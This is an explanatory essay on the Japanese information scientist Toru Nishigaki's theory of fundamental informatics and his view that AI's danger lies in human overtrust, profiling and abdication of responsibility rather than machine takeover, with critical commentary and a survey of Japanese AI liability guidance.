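# Toru Nishigaki on AI risk: human misuse and abdication rather than machine takeover

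## Who Nishigaki is and how he separates machines from living things

Toru Nishigaki (born 1948) is a Japanese information scientist and professor emeritus of the University of Tokyo. He holds that no machine will ever become an autonomous intelligence above humanity. He still thinks AI is dangerous, because people trust machines too much, use them to sort and govern others, and stop taking responsibility for the resulting decisions. His position follows from a theory of what separates a machine from a living thing, rather than from ordinary scepticism about the technology. He had developed the theory before the deep learning boom of the 2010s, and anyone who rejects it has much less reason to accept his reassurance about machines.

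He came to the subject as an engineer. The biographical note to *リンゴが何にも言わなくても* (2026), an interview in Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+, lists a senior research post at Hitachi, where he worked on computers, and a visiting post at Stanford University. An older note, at the end of his paper *The Range of Fundamental Informatics* (about 2012), adds a degree in mathematical engineering from the University of Tokyo and a doctorate in engineering. By then he was a professor at Tokyo's Graduate School of Interdisciplinary Information Studies, where his laboratory had been building a theory called fundamental informatics since the early 2000s. His books on AI grew out of that theory:

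- *Kiso Jōhōgaku* ("Fundamental Informatics", 2004) and its sequel *Zoku Kiso Jōhōgaku* (2008)
- *Seimei to Kikai o Tsunagu Chi* ("Knowledge That Connects Life and Machines", 2012)
- *AI Genron* (2018), roughly "Principles of AI", with the subtitle "The Rule of God and the Freedom of Humans"
- *The Frontier of Fundamental Informatics: Can Artificial Intelligence Live in its Own World?*, which Masaru Yoneyama (2019) reviewed in the journal *Socio-Informatics*
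- a book on AI ethics with Shigeo Kawashima (2019), whose doctoral thesis had applied fundamental informatics to online groups
- *AI Jinruigaku* ("AI Anthropology", May 2026), whose subtitle promises a "super-ethics" for the age of generative AI

In *生成AIは、われわれに幸福をもたらすのか？* (2026), Kodansha, which published both *AI Genron* and *AI Jinruigaku*, presents the newer book, *AI Jinruigaku*, as a "third way" between simply approving of AI and simply rejecting it. The fullest guide to *AI Genron* (2018) is Katsuya Yamamoto's review, *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron* (2019), which summarises the argument chapter by chapter and comments on it separately. The book's claims below come from that summary.

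### Information as meaning for a living thing

Fundamental informatics began partly with a teaching problem. Nishigaki recalls that able graduate students gave muddled answers when he asked them what information is and how to measure it. He also gives the example of a reader who finishes a thick book and says it contained little information. The book contains a great deal of information if one counts symbols, so the remark makes sense only if "information" means something else.

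The practice of counting symbols goes back to the communications engineer Claude Shannon, whose mid-century theory measures how efficiently a channel carries symbols, without regard to their meaning. Nishigaki accepts this theory as engineering but objects to scholars applying it to human conversation, as if a speaker packed meaning into a parcel and the listener unpacked it. He defines information as whatever brings about meaning for a living thing, where meaning includes value to that creature as well as dictionary definitions.

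He then distinguishes three layers of information, which he calls life, social and mechanical information. When someone reads a novel, the change in that person's memories and associations is life information, and it differs from reader to reader. When the reader puts the impression into shared words, it becomes social information. If the reader emails those words to a friend, the mail software processes them as symbols, by rules that don't depend on their meaning, and at this stage they are mechanical information. Mechanical information is a subset of social information, which is a subset of life information. Nishigaki therefore holds that data on a network does have meaning for people, though the meaning is dormant until someone interprets the data.

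Nishigaki thought that software that changes symbols as it passes them on was new and needed study. Older media mostly reproduced what a person had put into them, whereas an AI system transforms and multiplies symbols by rules unconnected with anyone's interpretation. The result can prompt entirely new meanings in the people who encounter it. This description, written about a decade before chatbots came into general use, fits them rather well.

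The theory belongs to a family that the literary scholar Bruce Clarke and the media theorist Mark Hansen named neo-cybernetics. In Norbert Wiener's original cybernetics, an observer outside a system describes how feedback steers it. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster, at the University of Illinois, put the observer into the model. At about the same time the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. It holds that a living thing continually makes itself, whereas a machine is made by something else and makes something other than itself. Maturana got the idea when he shone light into pigeons' eyes and found no clear correlation between its wavelength and the pattern of excitation in the retina. On Nishigaki's reading, the bird's nerves observe the world by reference to past experience alone, and the system is in that sense closed. The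 experiment is limited evidence for so broad a conclusion, but Nishigaki presents it as the origin of the idea, not as proof.

The word "closed" can mislead, since animals eat and breathe. Harashima (2015), in *Close-and-Open*, builds on Nishigaki's model and separates two senses of the word. A living system is materially open, and to that extent heteronomous, meaning subject to rules from outside. It is also informationally closed, and in that respect autonomous. No creature can get outside the world it has built from its own experience, and no one else can inspect that world from within. A machine is open because an outsider can inspect its workings. Nishigaki denies that informational closure amounts to solipsism, because many closed observers watch one another, and what they call the real world emerges from this mutual observation.

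### The test for autonomy

Nishigaki defines an autonomous system as one that determines its own rules of operation, and a heteronomous system as one that receives them from outside. He recognizes that a program that learns changes its own rules, and that in practice hardly anyone can predict its next output, so the difference may seem to disappear to an observer. In *AI Genron*, he addresses this problem in three steps.

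1. Who sets the rules of operation? Designers set a machine's rules, and a living thing makes its own.
2. Who changes them? A living thing alters its rules as it adapts to its surroundings. A learning machine appears to do the same, since its behaviour changes without anyone rewriting the program.
3. Could an outsider, in principle, know how the changing itself changes? In a machine, some higher rule governs the changes, and with enough patience an outsider could follow it. In a living thing that higher rule shifts as well, in ways no outsider can observe or predict.

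A neural network shows why he needs all three. Its output at step t is yₜ = f(xₜ, wₜ), where xₜ is the input and wₜ is a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a second formula, wₜ₊₁ = g(wₜ, xₜ), adjusts the weights to reduce an error that the engineers have defined (the input includes the correct answers, if there are any). The engineers chose f, g and the way to generate the starting weights w₀, though they did not choose the final weights and could not have guessed them. With f, g, w₀ and a full record of the inputs, anyone can compute w₁ from w₀ and x₀, w₂ from w₁ and x₁, and so on up to the output they want to explain. If the program draws random numbers, these are recorded as inputs too.

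Nishigaki defines a learning machine as one whose initial rules, and the rule by which inputs change them, were both fixed by someone outside it. Given the same inputs next year, it will behave the same way, and he points out that programmers rely on this when they debug. Letting the machine modify the second rule as well would not make it count as living, because a further formula, also from outside, would govern that modification.

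For living things, Nishigaki uses a different mathematical model, which he takes from von Foerster. The rule in force at any moment depends on past inputs and on earlier rules. It is a function of functions, or functional, and the observer cannot know its form. His example is a pet that usually eats its favourite food but may not today. The owner can guess why (it may be full or unwell, or its tastes may have changed) and can learn its habits, but cannot use them to calculate whether it will eat the food next time.

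The functional alone does not separate the pet from the network, because a network's weights also carry forward the history of their own changes. The distinction depends on the claim that the living thing's rule is unknowable even in principle. But an animal is a physical object too, and a complete enough record of its cells and surroundings might permit the same kind of replay. Nishigaki has no measurement to counter this objection. He answers that a description of the brain from outside captures only one side of the mind, because a mind is a world as its owner has made it from within. Readers who accept this will see a difference in kind between the pet and the network, while others will probably see two mechanisms, one of which we can currently read much better than the other.

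Nishigaki also distinguishes machines from living things by how they relate to time. "Program" means something written beforehand, and he describes a person who "converses" with the web as entering data that designers had anticipated and receiving output under rules they had anticipated. A living thing acts in time that does not repeat, and may respond to a new stimulus in a way it never has before. His claim about designers is now outdated, because nobody at an AI company foresees the particular requests that people type into a language model. The weaker point that the procedure for producing an answer existed before the request still holds. In the 2026 interview, he still describes machines as representing information as bits and calculating with them.

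Engineers use "autonomous" in a weaker sense. They call a car autonomous if it drives with nobody at the controls, and a software agent autonomous if it searches, writes and sends messages without asking for approval at each step. Nishigaki acknowledges that information engineering has many machines called autonomous. By his test, the car is heteronomous because its makers fixed how it learns and what counts as good driving. The two usages are compatible, since the engineers' concerns whether a person is supervising the machine at the moment and Nishigaki's concerns where its rules came from. An agent can run unsupervised for days and still be heteronomous, and the label does not indicate how much damage it could do in that time. Yamamoto, commenting on the book, finds the strict definition convincing because the public uses the word so vaguely.

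Nishigaki's test is also complicated to apply to people. In a company meeting, an employee is free to think anything, but the meeting takes up only remarks relevant to its topic, and the company will eventually drop someone who keeps making irrelevant ones. From the company's point of view, the employee behaves much like a heteronomous component, while the employee sees the constraint as simply how meetings are. Nishigaki builds this double view into his model of society, which he calls the hierarchical autonomous communication system. It helps explain how he can be so sure that machines cannot become living things and still worry that people will become like machines. He warns that if information technology keeps developing as it has, people will soon be reduced to units for mechanical information processing, tied to short-term profit.

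### What AI is for, and the world it copies

*AI Genron* asks throughout whether the knowledge sought through AI serves the practical aim of living, which humans share with every other creature, or the theoretical aim of reaching absolute and universal truth. Nishigaki calls the object of the theoretical aim absolute knowledge, meaning truth that holds independently of any living observer. His theory leaves little room for such knowledge. In his account, a creature tries something, finds it useful and retains the choice as meaningful, and knowledge grows out of this cycle and always depends on it. He therefore wants AI to serve as an intelligence amplifier, a machine that strengthens human judgement rather than replacing it.

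Nishigaki thinks AI researchers remain confused about whether they are imitating human knowledge or trying to surpass it. He finds the same confusion in the singularity hypothesis, the prediction that machine intelligence will overtake ours and transform civilisation. In Yamamoto's summary, researchers in the 1950s and 1960s hoped to arrive at absolute truth by combining logical symbols at high speed. Those of the 1980s combined pieces of expert knowledge to get more useful knowledge. In the 2010s researchers hoped for machines with humanlike minds and emotions, although Nishigaki sees no fundamental change of paradigm behind this hope.

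Nishigaki finds an underlying assumption of naive realism, which AI researchers share with most of the public. Naive realism is the belief that the world exists objectively, just as it is, and that we take our place in it. If that were true, a machine could hold a copy of the world, perhaps a better one than any person has. Nishigaki credits Descartes and Leibniz with establishing this view and notes that philosophers since Kant have criticised it thoroughly. A wide gap still separates that later philosophy from AI research.

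Nishigaki argues that a Google network that learned to recognise images of cats had sorted patterns in a way that happened to match ours. He was replying to people who said the experiment showed that AI had begun to learn human concepts unaided. His counterexample is yellowtail, which Japanese shops sell as *hamachi* if it is farmed and *buri* if it is wild. The fish look alike, and the distinction exists because buyers and sellers have a use for it. The example works well against a system that sees only pictures, but less well against a language model, which has absorbed a great deal of text about how people use both words. Nishigaki could fairly answer that the model got the distinction from people who needed it to buy fish.

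He also considers a more careful realism. The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux argues that thought can reach things as they are apart from us. In his view, the facts of the world are absolute, even though they might have been otherwise, and mathematics can describe them. This would give AI research a better foundation than naive realism does, but *AI Genron* concludes, after a chapter on it, that AI cannot rest on it alone. Nishigaki regards even a statement about the universe before any observer existed as a scientific hypothesis, a story that most scientists believe for now and may later correct. A realist would agree that scientists correct such stories, and would add that they do so because the world turns out to differ from them.

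## The predicted superintelligence: why he does not expect it

Nishigaki's arguments work better against some versions of the singularity hypothesis than others. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could improve its own design. Each generation would be better at designing the next, so the generations would come faster and faster until one far surpassed human intelligence. The encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* calls this the most popular version. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, Nishigaki's main target, emphasizes the human brain more. In his version, engineers would work out how the brain functions and rebuild it in a computer, and people would eventually upload their minds.

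The idea of superintelligence reached Japanese engineers well before chatbots did. In January 2015 Masahiko Tsukamoto of Kobe University introduced a feature on it in the computing magazine *Jōhō Shori*. He wrote that most people had imagined since childhood that computers might one day become smarter than humans, but tended to overlook that those computers would then speed up science. The introduction to a Hitachi interview with Nishigaki mentions AlphaGo's victory over a Go champion, gives 2045 as the predicted date, and presents him as a cool-headed observer of the excitement.

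In *The Conditions for Feasible AI Technology* (2019), Nishigaki calls the hypothesis a "dream" that distracts from the features of real systems. He also warned that the AI boom would soon fade unless engineers learned to cope with the errors of statistical processing and schools taught a broader idea of information. The boom did not fade, and he has kept returning to the hypothesis. The National Diet Library's record of *AI Jinruigaku* lists the hypothesis as the last topic of the first chapter, after deep learning and large language models.

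### A copied brain, sorted pictures and a network of machines

Nishigaki objects to how Kurzweil expects superintelligence to be reached. In Yamamoto's summary of *AI Genron*, transhumanists (people who want technology to carry humanity past its biological limits) hope to reach absolute knowledge by reverse-engineering the brain. But the human brain is imperfect. Engineers who study it from outside and build what they find into a computer are imitating human knowledge, and nothing guarantees that the imitation will surpass the original. Nishigaki calls this a serious contradiction in the transhumanist programme.

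The objection is fair against anyone who thinks an accurate copy of a brain would be enough by itself to produce superintelligence. But a copy need not run at the speed of the original. One that ran a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, and its owners could run thousands of copies at once. Each would have every flaw of the original person but still outdo that person at many tasks. Nishigaki takes superintelligence to require absolute knowledge, which nobody can reach on his own theory, whereas the singularity hypothesis requires only machines that are better than we are. His argument also doesn't address Good's version, in which a machine improves its own design, because that machine need not have started as a copy of a brain.

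He was equally unimpressed by a 2012 experiment that many people took as a sign that brain-like computers would come to have minds. Researchers at Google and Stanford fed a neural network ten million unlabeled still images from YouTube videos, and one unit in the network came to respond most strongly to cats' faces. Nishigaki used his example of farmed and wild yellowtail to criticize this experiment. He accepts that deep learning is useful, but thinks its usefulness has nothing to do with the way people handle concepts.

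Even if he is right about that, it doesn't follow that such systems must remain less capable than we are. A scanner that separated farmed fish from wild by their fat content would help a fishmonger even if it had no concept of either. The yellowtail example does show that success at sorting pictures was poor evidence that a machine mind was coming, which was worth pointing out in 2018.

A third possibility, which Nishigaki takes more seriously, is that a network of machines becomes a general intelligence, rather than any single machine. In his view, many specialised AI systems exchanging information through cloud computing would come closer to a general AI than anything else. He still doubts that this cloud AI network would surpass us, because people write the descriptions by which it operates. He concludes that fundamental informatics gives no grounds for promising that the network would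 reach absolute knowledge.

But a system can outperform the people who wrote its description. AlphaGo's programmers wrote the procedure by which it learned, and they could not have beaten it at Go. Nishigaki could answer that people chose the game and decided what counts as winning. That is true, and it supports his claim that the machine is heteronomous, meaning that its rules come from outside, but it does little to show how far the machine can outperform its programmers.

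### Chance within a known set, and real novelty

The objections to copied brains and cloud networks are only that nobody can guarantee success. Nishigaki's argument about novelty goes further by giving a reason why an algorithm could never do something that living things do. He uses a distinction from Meillassoux, whose realism he otherwise declines to adopt as a foundation for AI.

Before a die is thrown, we know the possible results, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and the probability of each, 1/6, but not which one will come up. Meillassoux considers this kind of chance close to necessity, because the list of results and their odds exist before the throw. He uses "contingency" only for the appearance of an event or a law that was not on any list. He calls the items on a settled list "potentialities" and the world's capacity to produce something that was on no list "virtuality".

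Meillassoux supports the distinction with set theory. Georg Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members, so there is no largest set. Meillassoux infers that there is no complete set of possible worlds to which anyone could assign probabilities. He uses this to answer the objection that if the laws of nature could change without reason, we would expect them to change all the time, and they don't. He argues that this expectation relies on probabilities, which require a complete set. A stable world may therefore simply continue, he concludes, and science can work within that stability.

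For Nishigaki, a machine works only with potentialities, because it answers from a probability model built from past data. A living thing also draws on virtuality when it tries to survive in situations that nobody has met before. His example of real novelty is the origin of life. He argues that as long as an AI system is programmed by algorithms, it has no access to virtuality and in that sense will not surpass human beings.

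A language model fits the first half of this description rather well. It has a fixed vocabulary of word fragments, and at each step it computes the probability that each one comes next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). If the vocabulary has 50,000 fragments, any thousand-fragment text the model writes belongs to a fixed set of 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible texts.

But every text of that length that a person could write with the same fragments is also on the list, including proofs that no one has thought of yet. If belonging to the list rules out novelty, then written human mathematics is not novel either. Nishigaki could reply that a mathematician thinks of a proof first and then writes it in symbols, rather than picking it from a list. This may well be right about mathematicians, but it is a difference in how texts are produced, so we can't use it to determine which texts a machine is unable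 to produce.

Meillassoux attributes virtuality to the world as a whole, not to living things in particular, which creates a further difficulty for Nishigaki's use of the idea. If matter once gave rise to life without precedent, nothing in Meillassoux's philosophy rules out a similarly unprecedented event in computers. Nishigaki needs his own theory of autonomy to rule this out, so his argument from novelty depends more on the rest of his system than it appears to.

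He put the point more simply in the May 2026 interview with Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+, using abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that best explains it. Someone who finds the ground wet in the morning infers that it rained overnight, but a neighbour may have watered it to keep the dust down, or a pipe may be leaking. Nishigaki says that people form different hypotheses because their experience differs, and that this is how they cope with entirely new situations, whereas AI relies on past data alone. The example is odd for his purpose, because rain, watering and leaks are all familiar causes that a language model will readily list, and choosing among them is a matter of potentialities.

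One can hold a view of this kind without relying on Meillassoux. According to Jaehoon Lee's (2025) review of *The AI Mirror*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in the book that many current systems are backward-looking and reflect our past practices with distortions. Vallor worries about what this does to people's ability to shape themselves, a concern close to Nishigaki's.

### Evidence from mathematics in 2026

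Whether a system that learns from past data can produce something new is partly an empirical question, and the evidence on it was much better by late 2026 than what Nishigaki had in 2018.

Hokuto Konno, a mathematician at the University of Tokyo, predicted in a November 2026 note to prospective graduate students that people would remember 2026 as the year AI's effect on mathematics passed a threshold. Konno wrote that simply asking an AI a question was now enough to get new results. On the plainest reading of Nishigaki's claim, a system confined to past data should not be able to produce them.

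Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026) are less impressed. In September they argued in MIT Technology Review that the mathematical breakthroughs AI companies had announced in the preceding months were less novel than they first appeared. Their criticism concerns those announcements, whereas Konno was writing two months later, about a field moving so fast that Konno's own opinions changed every few months.

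Nishigaki could reply that a proof found by an AI system was a potentiality all along, because it is a chain of steps in a formal system, and that a person posed the question. He would be right on both points, but they apply equally when a mathematician proves someone else's conjecture, and nobody calls that proof unoriginal for those reasons. This reply would preserve the philosophical distinction, but he would have to give up any forecast about what machines can discover.

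AI systems that succeed in mathematics may not succeed at everything else. With a proof checker, a system can find out immediately whether a step is valid, whereas feedback for a person in an unfamiliar situation is often slow and hard to get. If AI systems do worse in such situations, the reason may be the lack of quick feedback rather than the difference between potentiality and virtuality.

Konno also explains the human advantage in a way that fits the evidence better than Nishigaki's version. Konno thinks the new results come so easily because nobody has yet put many existing questions to an AI. Once those questions run out, Konno expects the lead to pass to mathematicians with deep bodily experience of the subject, because a person who has never worked through the simple cases by hand cannot even ask the next question. Konno thinks AI can greatly strengthen the understanding a person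 has already built up but cannot replace the experience behind it, which is close to Nishigaki's hope for an intelligence amplifier. Konno is predicting who will choose the problems, and events could prove the prediction wrong.

The May interview is Nishigaki's latest known statement on the subject, which came before both the September article and Konno's note. His remark that AI relies only on past data is therefore his position as of May.

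### Why the idea appeals: the argument from monotheism

If superintelligence is as unlikely as Nishigaki believes, he owes some explanation of why so many able people expect it. *AI Genron* finds one in the history of religion. Yamamoto reports three elements that Nishigaki thinks transhumanism inherited from monotheism:

- A creator God made the universe according to a plan of salvation, so an intelligence above the human exists.
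- The plan has a rational order, or Logos. Christianity joined this to the Greek belief that correct reasoning leads to truth.
- A chosen few can read that order and act on it for everyone else. They were once the clergy.

In Nishigaki's account, Paul's teaching that believers are saved opened Christianity to non-Jews, and Rome's rulers found the religion useful for keeping order. He gives special importance to the Council of Nicaea in 325, which he credits with making the Trinity orthodox (the council mainly settled that the Son is of one substance with the Father, and the fuller doctrine came later in the century). A doctrine in which a man is also God brings humans and God close together, and he traces to it the uncertainty over whether AI should imitate humans or surpass them. The Enlightenment then turned salvation into progress. Calvinists came to treat worldly success as a sign of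 God's favour, and Nishigaki sees rich technologists as their heirs, a new elect. For the many who don't share that wealth, the singularity hypothesis serves as a new mystical story. He fears that its promoters could get people to treat a machine's output as an oracle.

Scholars of religion have made related claims. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci attributes belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Judaeo-Christian ideas about the end of the world, and notes that other approaches are common in Japan. Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Artificial Religion*, also finds Western religious culture in AI, but adds existential longings that all people share. Similarly, *Mirai Gijutsu no Rinri* ("The Ethics of Future Technology"), a Japanese book from Keiso Shobo, traces the wish to build a mechanical mind to antiquity and to humanity in general.

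Japan is a difficult case for a strong form of the thesis. In September 2015 more than 600 people attended a "Singularity Summit" in Tokyo, which WIRED Japan held with the economy ministry's support, according to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015). Dentsu-ho says that the speakers included Hiroshi Yamakawa and Yuji Ichisugi, who presented plans for a general AI modelled on the whole human brain, an approach much like the one Nishigaki criticises in Kurzweil. More recently Hitachi, his former employer, published a conversation with the Kyoto philosopher Yasuo Deguchi under a title to the effect that the singularity has already come. Nishigaki can reply that Japan imported the idea, and he may be right. But the idea spread easily to a country with few Christians, so its appeal does not depend on monotheism.

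Even a perfect history of the idea would not refute the prediction, which depends on what machines can do. Johannes Kepler looked for laws of planetary motion because he believed that God had made a geometrical cosmos, and the planets do follow the laws he found. But if the history shows that people expect superintelligence because it resembles a salvation they already hoped for, then the number of believers is weak evidence that superintelligence will arrive. The history can also explain features of the prediction, such as the prominence of immortality.

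Nishigaki's讨论 of Jewish influence in computer science deserves to be dropped from the account. He dwells on this influence, pointing out that many leading computer scientists, among them Kurzweil and the founders of Google, are of Jewish descent. But people's descent doesn't show what they believe, and a list of prominent names picked to fit a conclusion doesn't establish a cause. The doctrines his history relies on, the Trinity and Calvinist predestination, are Christian anyway. The remark also echoes an old antisemitic habit of explaining modern institutions by Jewish influence.

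### What exactly he denies

Nishigaki is firm that no machine can be autonomous in his sense, but his wording on superhuman intelligence is often weaker. In Yamamoto's summary, building an AI that pursues knowledge beyond the human by copying a brain "ought to be difficult", and the cloud AI network is not guaranteed to succeed. Nishigaki says that AI will not surpass us only in his argument from novelty, and there only in a particular sense. Yamamoto's own comment that the book finds no possibility of transhumanism being realised makes the book sound more uniform than his summary does.

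Nishigaki treats the limit on machine autonomy as already settled, but in the year *AI Genron* appeared, another Japanese researcher treated it as an open question. Takahashi (2023), in a paper first presented in Japanese in June 2018, lists six constraints that might keep machines below the human level, including limits on autonomy, on a system's ability to improve its own structure, and on the energy efficiency of computing. The future could take a different course depending on whether each constraint holds.

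Nishigaki does not explicitly deny that AI could cause human extinction. Yamamoto's summary of *AI Genron*, the abstract of the 2019 paper and the 2026 interview do not raise the subject. He denies that AI will become an intelligence above humanity, but that would rule out extinction by AI only if AI had to surpass humanity to cause it. He comes closest to the subject in his discussion of speculative realism, where a living thing survives by attending to what matters to it and ignoring the rest. It can die because it loses interest in everything, or because its interests expand until it dissolves. Nishigaki connects AI with the second kind of death, which he takes as a stern warning about the future that AI opens up, in which people who try to take in everything decline into endless madness.

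## Decisions made with AI: investment advice, profiling and schoolwork

The dangers Nishigaki sees in AI don't require superhuman intelligence, and most could arise with software that a bank or school already uses. His main worry is abdication, in which people hand a judgement to a machine and then stop taking responsibility for the result. *AI Genron* discusses this in relation to free will, and one of its examples is an investor who has made a bad decision.

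### An investor with nobody to blame

Nishigaki first considers brain determinism, the view that decisions are only the outcome of chemical changes in the brain and free will doesn't exist. According to Yamamoto, he thinks this view presupposes naive realism, which he rejects. He then turns to compatibilism, which holds that people can be responsible even if physical causes determine what they do. In the version he uses, people are responsible for the result of a choice if they could have chosen something else, but have an excuse if they had only one option.

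From there the argument runs as follows:

1. A machine follows its algorithm, so it has no alternatives and cannot be responsible.
2. In a network of people and AI systems, someone who receives advice can't tell which of them it came from.
3. An investor who loses money can therefore claim that an AI gave the instruction. The claim may be false, but the temptation to make it is strong.
4. Human and machine contributions to a decision become so entangled that nobody can separate them.
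5. The concept of responsibility itself becomes vague, and may collapse.

The argument too quickly extends its conclusion about the machine to the investor, who could have ignored the advice even though the machine could not have done otherwise. Nishigaki's own condition for responsibility is the ability to do otherwise, so the investor is responsible for the purchase and cannot excuse it by blaming the AI.

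The machine does change the adviser's share of the blame. If a human broker recommends a worthless stock, both broker and client had alternatives, and they can argue over how much each is at fault. If a program replaces the broker, part of the blame falls on something that cannot bear it, unless the people behind the program accept it. Nishigaki fears that they won't. He foresees a system of irresponsibility in which a few people use AI to satisfy their wish to dominate and nobody holds them accountable for the harm. Yamamoto, commenting on the book, adds that operators will come to use AI to avoid responsibility.

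### How Japanese law would treat the loss

One reply is that courts can hold people liable for what a tool does without finding that the tool has free will. *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, issued in April 2026 by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), explains how existing law might do this with AI. The guidance creates no new rules and courts may disagree with it, but it still matters because Japan's AI Act does little in this area. According to an August 2026 newsletter from One Asia Lawyers Group, the Act contains no penalties, and only one of its 28 articles effectively addresses companies.

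METI's summary slides give unclear responsibility as one reason why companies hesitate to adopt AI. Nishigaki also starts from unclear responsibility, but he has the opposite worry, that it will make people rely on machines too freely.

Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, people are negligent if they could have foreseen the damage and broke a duty to avoid it. Liability also requires an infringed legal interest, actual damage and a causal link, but it does not require the machine to have had a choice. The level of care required depends on the size of the risk, the importance of the interest and what a reasonable person in that occupation would do.

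METI thinks most current AI only assists human decisions, and that adopting the AI's output in such cases does not, in principle, raise or lower the user's duty of care. In one of its hypothetical cases, an AI system recommends that a delivery driver take a narrow road unfit for large vehicles. The driver hesitates but follows the route because the schedule is tight, then runs off the road and damages a customer's goods. METI considers the driver likely to be at fault, which would make the carrier liable as employer. It also cites a real dispute from 2018, in which a motorist sued the makers of a car navigation system after scratching a car on an overgrown road. The Fukushima District Court rejected the claim because the motorist should have judged the road independently.

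This approach deals with two of Nishigaki's difficulties. The client of an investment firm doesn't have to find out whether a person or a program wrote the recommendation, because the firm owes the same care either way. A court doesn't have to divide the decision between human and machine, because the machine is not a party to the case. If the court finds that several people or companies negligently caused the damage together, Article 719 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

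Developers and suppliers can also be liable, though METI expects this to be rare when a person makes the final decision. Japanese courts have held a manufacturer liable for failing to explain important information about a blood pump in a heart-lung machine. They have also ruled against a company that leased out karaoke equipment without checking that its customer had applied for a copyright licence.

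METI's closest case to Nishigaki's investor is a lawyer who asks an AI system to analyze a client's dispute, finds that the analysis matches the lawyer's own view, and does no separate research. Many of the precedents in the analysis turn out not to exist, and the client loses in court. METI classes the system as assistive and expects the lawyer to assess whether its output is correct. The same reasoning would probably apply to a financial adviser who passed on a chatbot's recommendation.

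The guidance wouldn't settle the case of an investor who asked the chatbot directly, because it covers harm to third parties and mostly leaves users' own losses to their contracts. One opinion in METI's study group, given in discussion of the delivery case, was that such contracts usually limit the AI company's liability to intent or gross negligence. If a chatbot's terms were similar, the investor would normally bear the loss, though that may be harsh.

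Nishigaki's fear applies more strongly when AI replaces a human decision. METI would allow this if the AI brings benefits that are hard to get with a person involved, and if it works at least as accurately and safely as a reasonable person. METI uses the cash machine as its model. Nobody at the bank approves each withdrawal, so when a thief uses a stolen card, Japanese courts look at how the bank set up and managed the whole system. Similarly, a company that replaces human decisions with AI must design the work process properly and monitor it, but has no duty to catch every bad output.

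A customer could therefore suffer damage even though the company and the developer both took reasonable care. Product liability does not require negligence, but in Japan it applies only to movable goods. It can cover a robot with defective software, but not software on its own (the European Union's revised directive covers both). If only software is involved, the customer might have to bear the loss with nobody to sue. This comes close to Nishigaki's conclusion, although the law has always treated some accidents as nobody's fault, and the company is still responsible for its decision to automate.

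According to the minutes of the study group's January 2026 meeting, the draft called this category "judgement-respecting" AI. The group discussed a concern that the name might make readers think they had a duty to respect the machine's judgement.

For Nishigaki, responsibility involves more than paying compensation. Hideaki Sato's paper *人工知能の罪* ("The Guilt of Artificial Intelligence") discusses the view that there is no point in punishing an AI that doesn't experience punishment as a burden. Deleting a dangerous program may prevent further harm, but on this view it is a safety measure rather than a punishment. Blame can therefore fall only on a person, if it falls on anyone. Civil law can make a company compensate its customers, but its employees can all still go on approving the machine's recommendations without reading them.

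### Labels and oracles

Liability law also depends on victims knowing what happened to them, but someone marked as a poor risk by an automated system may never find out. Nishigaki is seriously concerned about systems that efficiently analyse and label people, and he fears that AI may one day serve as a cover for racism. Suppose an employer wants to reject applicants of a certain origin. A program that scores them partly by address could produce much the same result, and the employer could then cite the score as the reason.

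A cover implies that someone has something to hide, but Yamamoto adds the case in which a system learns existing prejudices from its data and reinforces them without anyone intending to discriminate. The examples of credit scoring and predicting reoffending also come from Yamamoto, as does the comparison with George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The comparison only partly fits Nishigaki's argument, because Orwell's Party watches and punishes its subjects, whereas the rulers Nishigaki fears depend more on belief.

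Nishigaki points out that an AI system is a machine that people can secretly manipulate. If its operators make it seem like a quasi-subject, with a mind of its own, they can present its output to the public as an oracle. He calls this a skilful religious rule of the 21st century. The operators would take the place of the clergy in his history of monotheism, since only they would have access to the source and everyone else would have to trust them. He recalls that a religion that arose to save poor and oppressed people later became a tool for exploiting many of them and destroying their cultures, and he thinks myths about AI could be used in the same way.

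If a machine's rules always come from outside, as Nishigaki's distinction between machines and living things implies, then saying "the AI decided" always leaves out the people who set those rules. Those people may not have intended a particular label or even be able to explain it. The warning doesn't depend on his doubts about superintelligence, because a system that was usually right would make a more convincing oracle than one that often failed. It depends more on whether people readily believe what such systems produce, since a public that distrusted AI companies would be hard to govern in this way. Yamamoto's summary reports no evidence on how readily they do.

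Nishigaki returned to the theme in *Digital Shakai no Wana* ("The Trap of Digital Society", 2023). Seiichiro Sakurai's slides on the ethical and social issues of technology, *社会情報学とELSI* (2025), quote a passage on artificial general intelligence, AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work. Nishigaki calls the advertising claim that generative AI leads to such AI a malicious illusion that serves efficient exploitation. He reasons that human language grows out of meaning made by bodily action, while generative AI only manipulates digital data at high speed.

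Sakurai expects such general systems fairly soon, but without a self or free will, and concludes that people can keep the ethical problems under control for now. This should reassure Nishigaki less, because part of what worries him is control by a few companies and their owners.

### Schoolwork and the habit of guessing

In his May 2026 interview with Asahi Shimbun GLOBE+, Nishigaki says people should use AI for things they can judge themselves, and should keep the initiative. He approves of asking an AI for a forgotten Chinese character or English spelling, or having it check English writing, because the user can more or less tell whether the answer is right.

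The spelling example works for an adult who once knew the word and will recognise it, but a child meeting the word for the first time has nothing to compare the answer with. The rule is therefore much stricter for beginners, which fits Nishigaki's advice that schools should be cautious with generative AI in particular.

Another of his reasons concerns language itself. When a small child says "I'm hungry", the words come from a bodily need, and he regards this as the basis of all later language. A language model's sentences have no such origin. He admires the engineering, but he calls it the height of folly to accept the technology uncritically and train children to use it while they are still acquiring language. He does not consider learning to write accurate prompts quickly a great achievement, since the model is only processing statistics.

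Nishigaki also uses the example of "Ringo no Uta" ("The Apple Song"), a hit from just after the war, in which the singer sings of understanding an apple's feelings well although it says nothing. Listeners grasp the line at once even though apples have no feelings, and he thinks people grow up by using this kind of imagination on one another.

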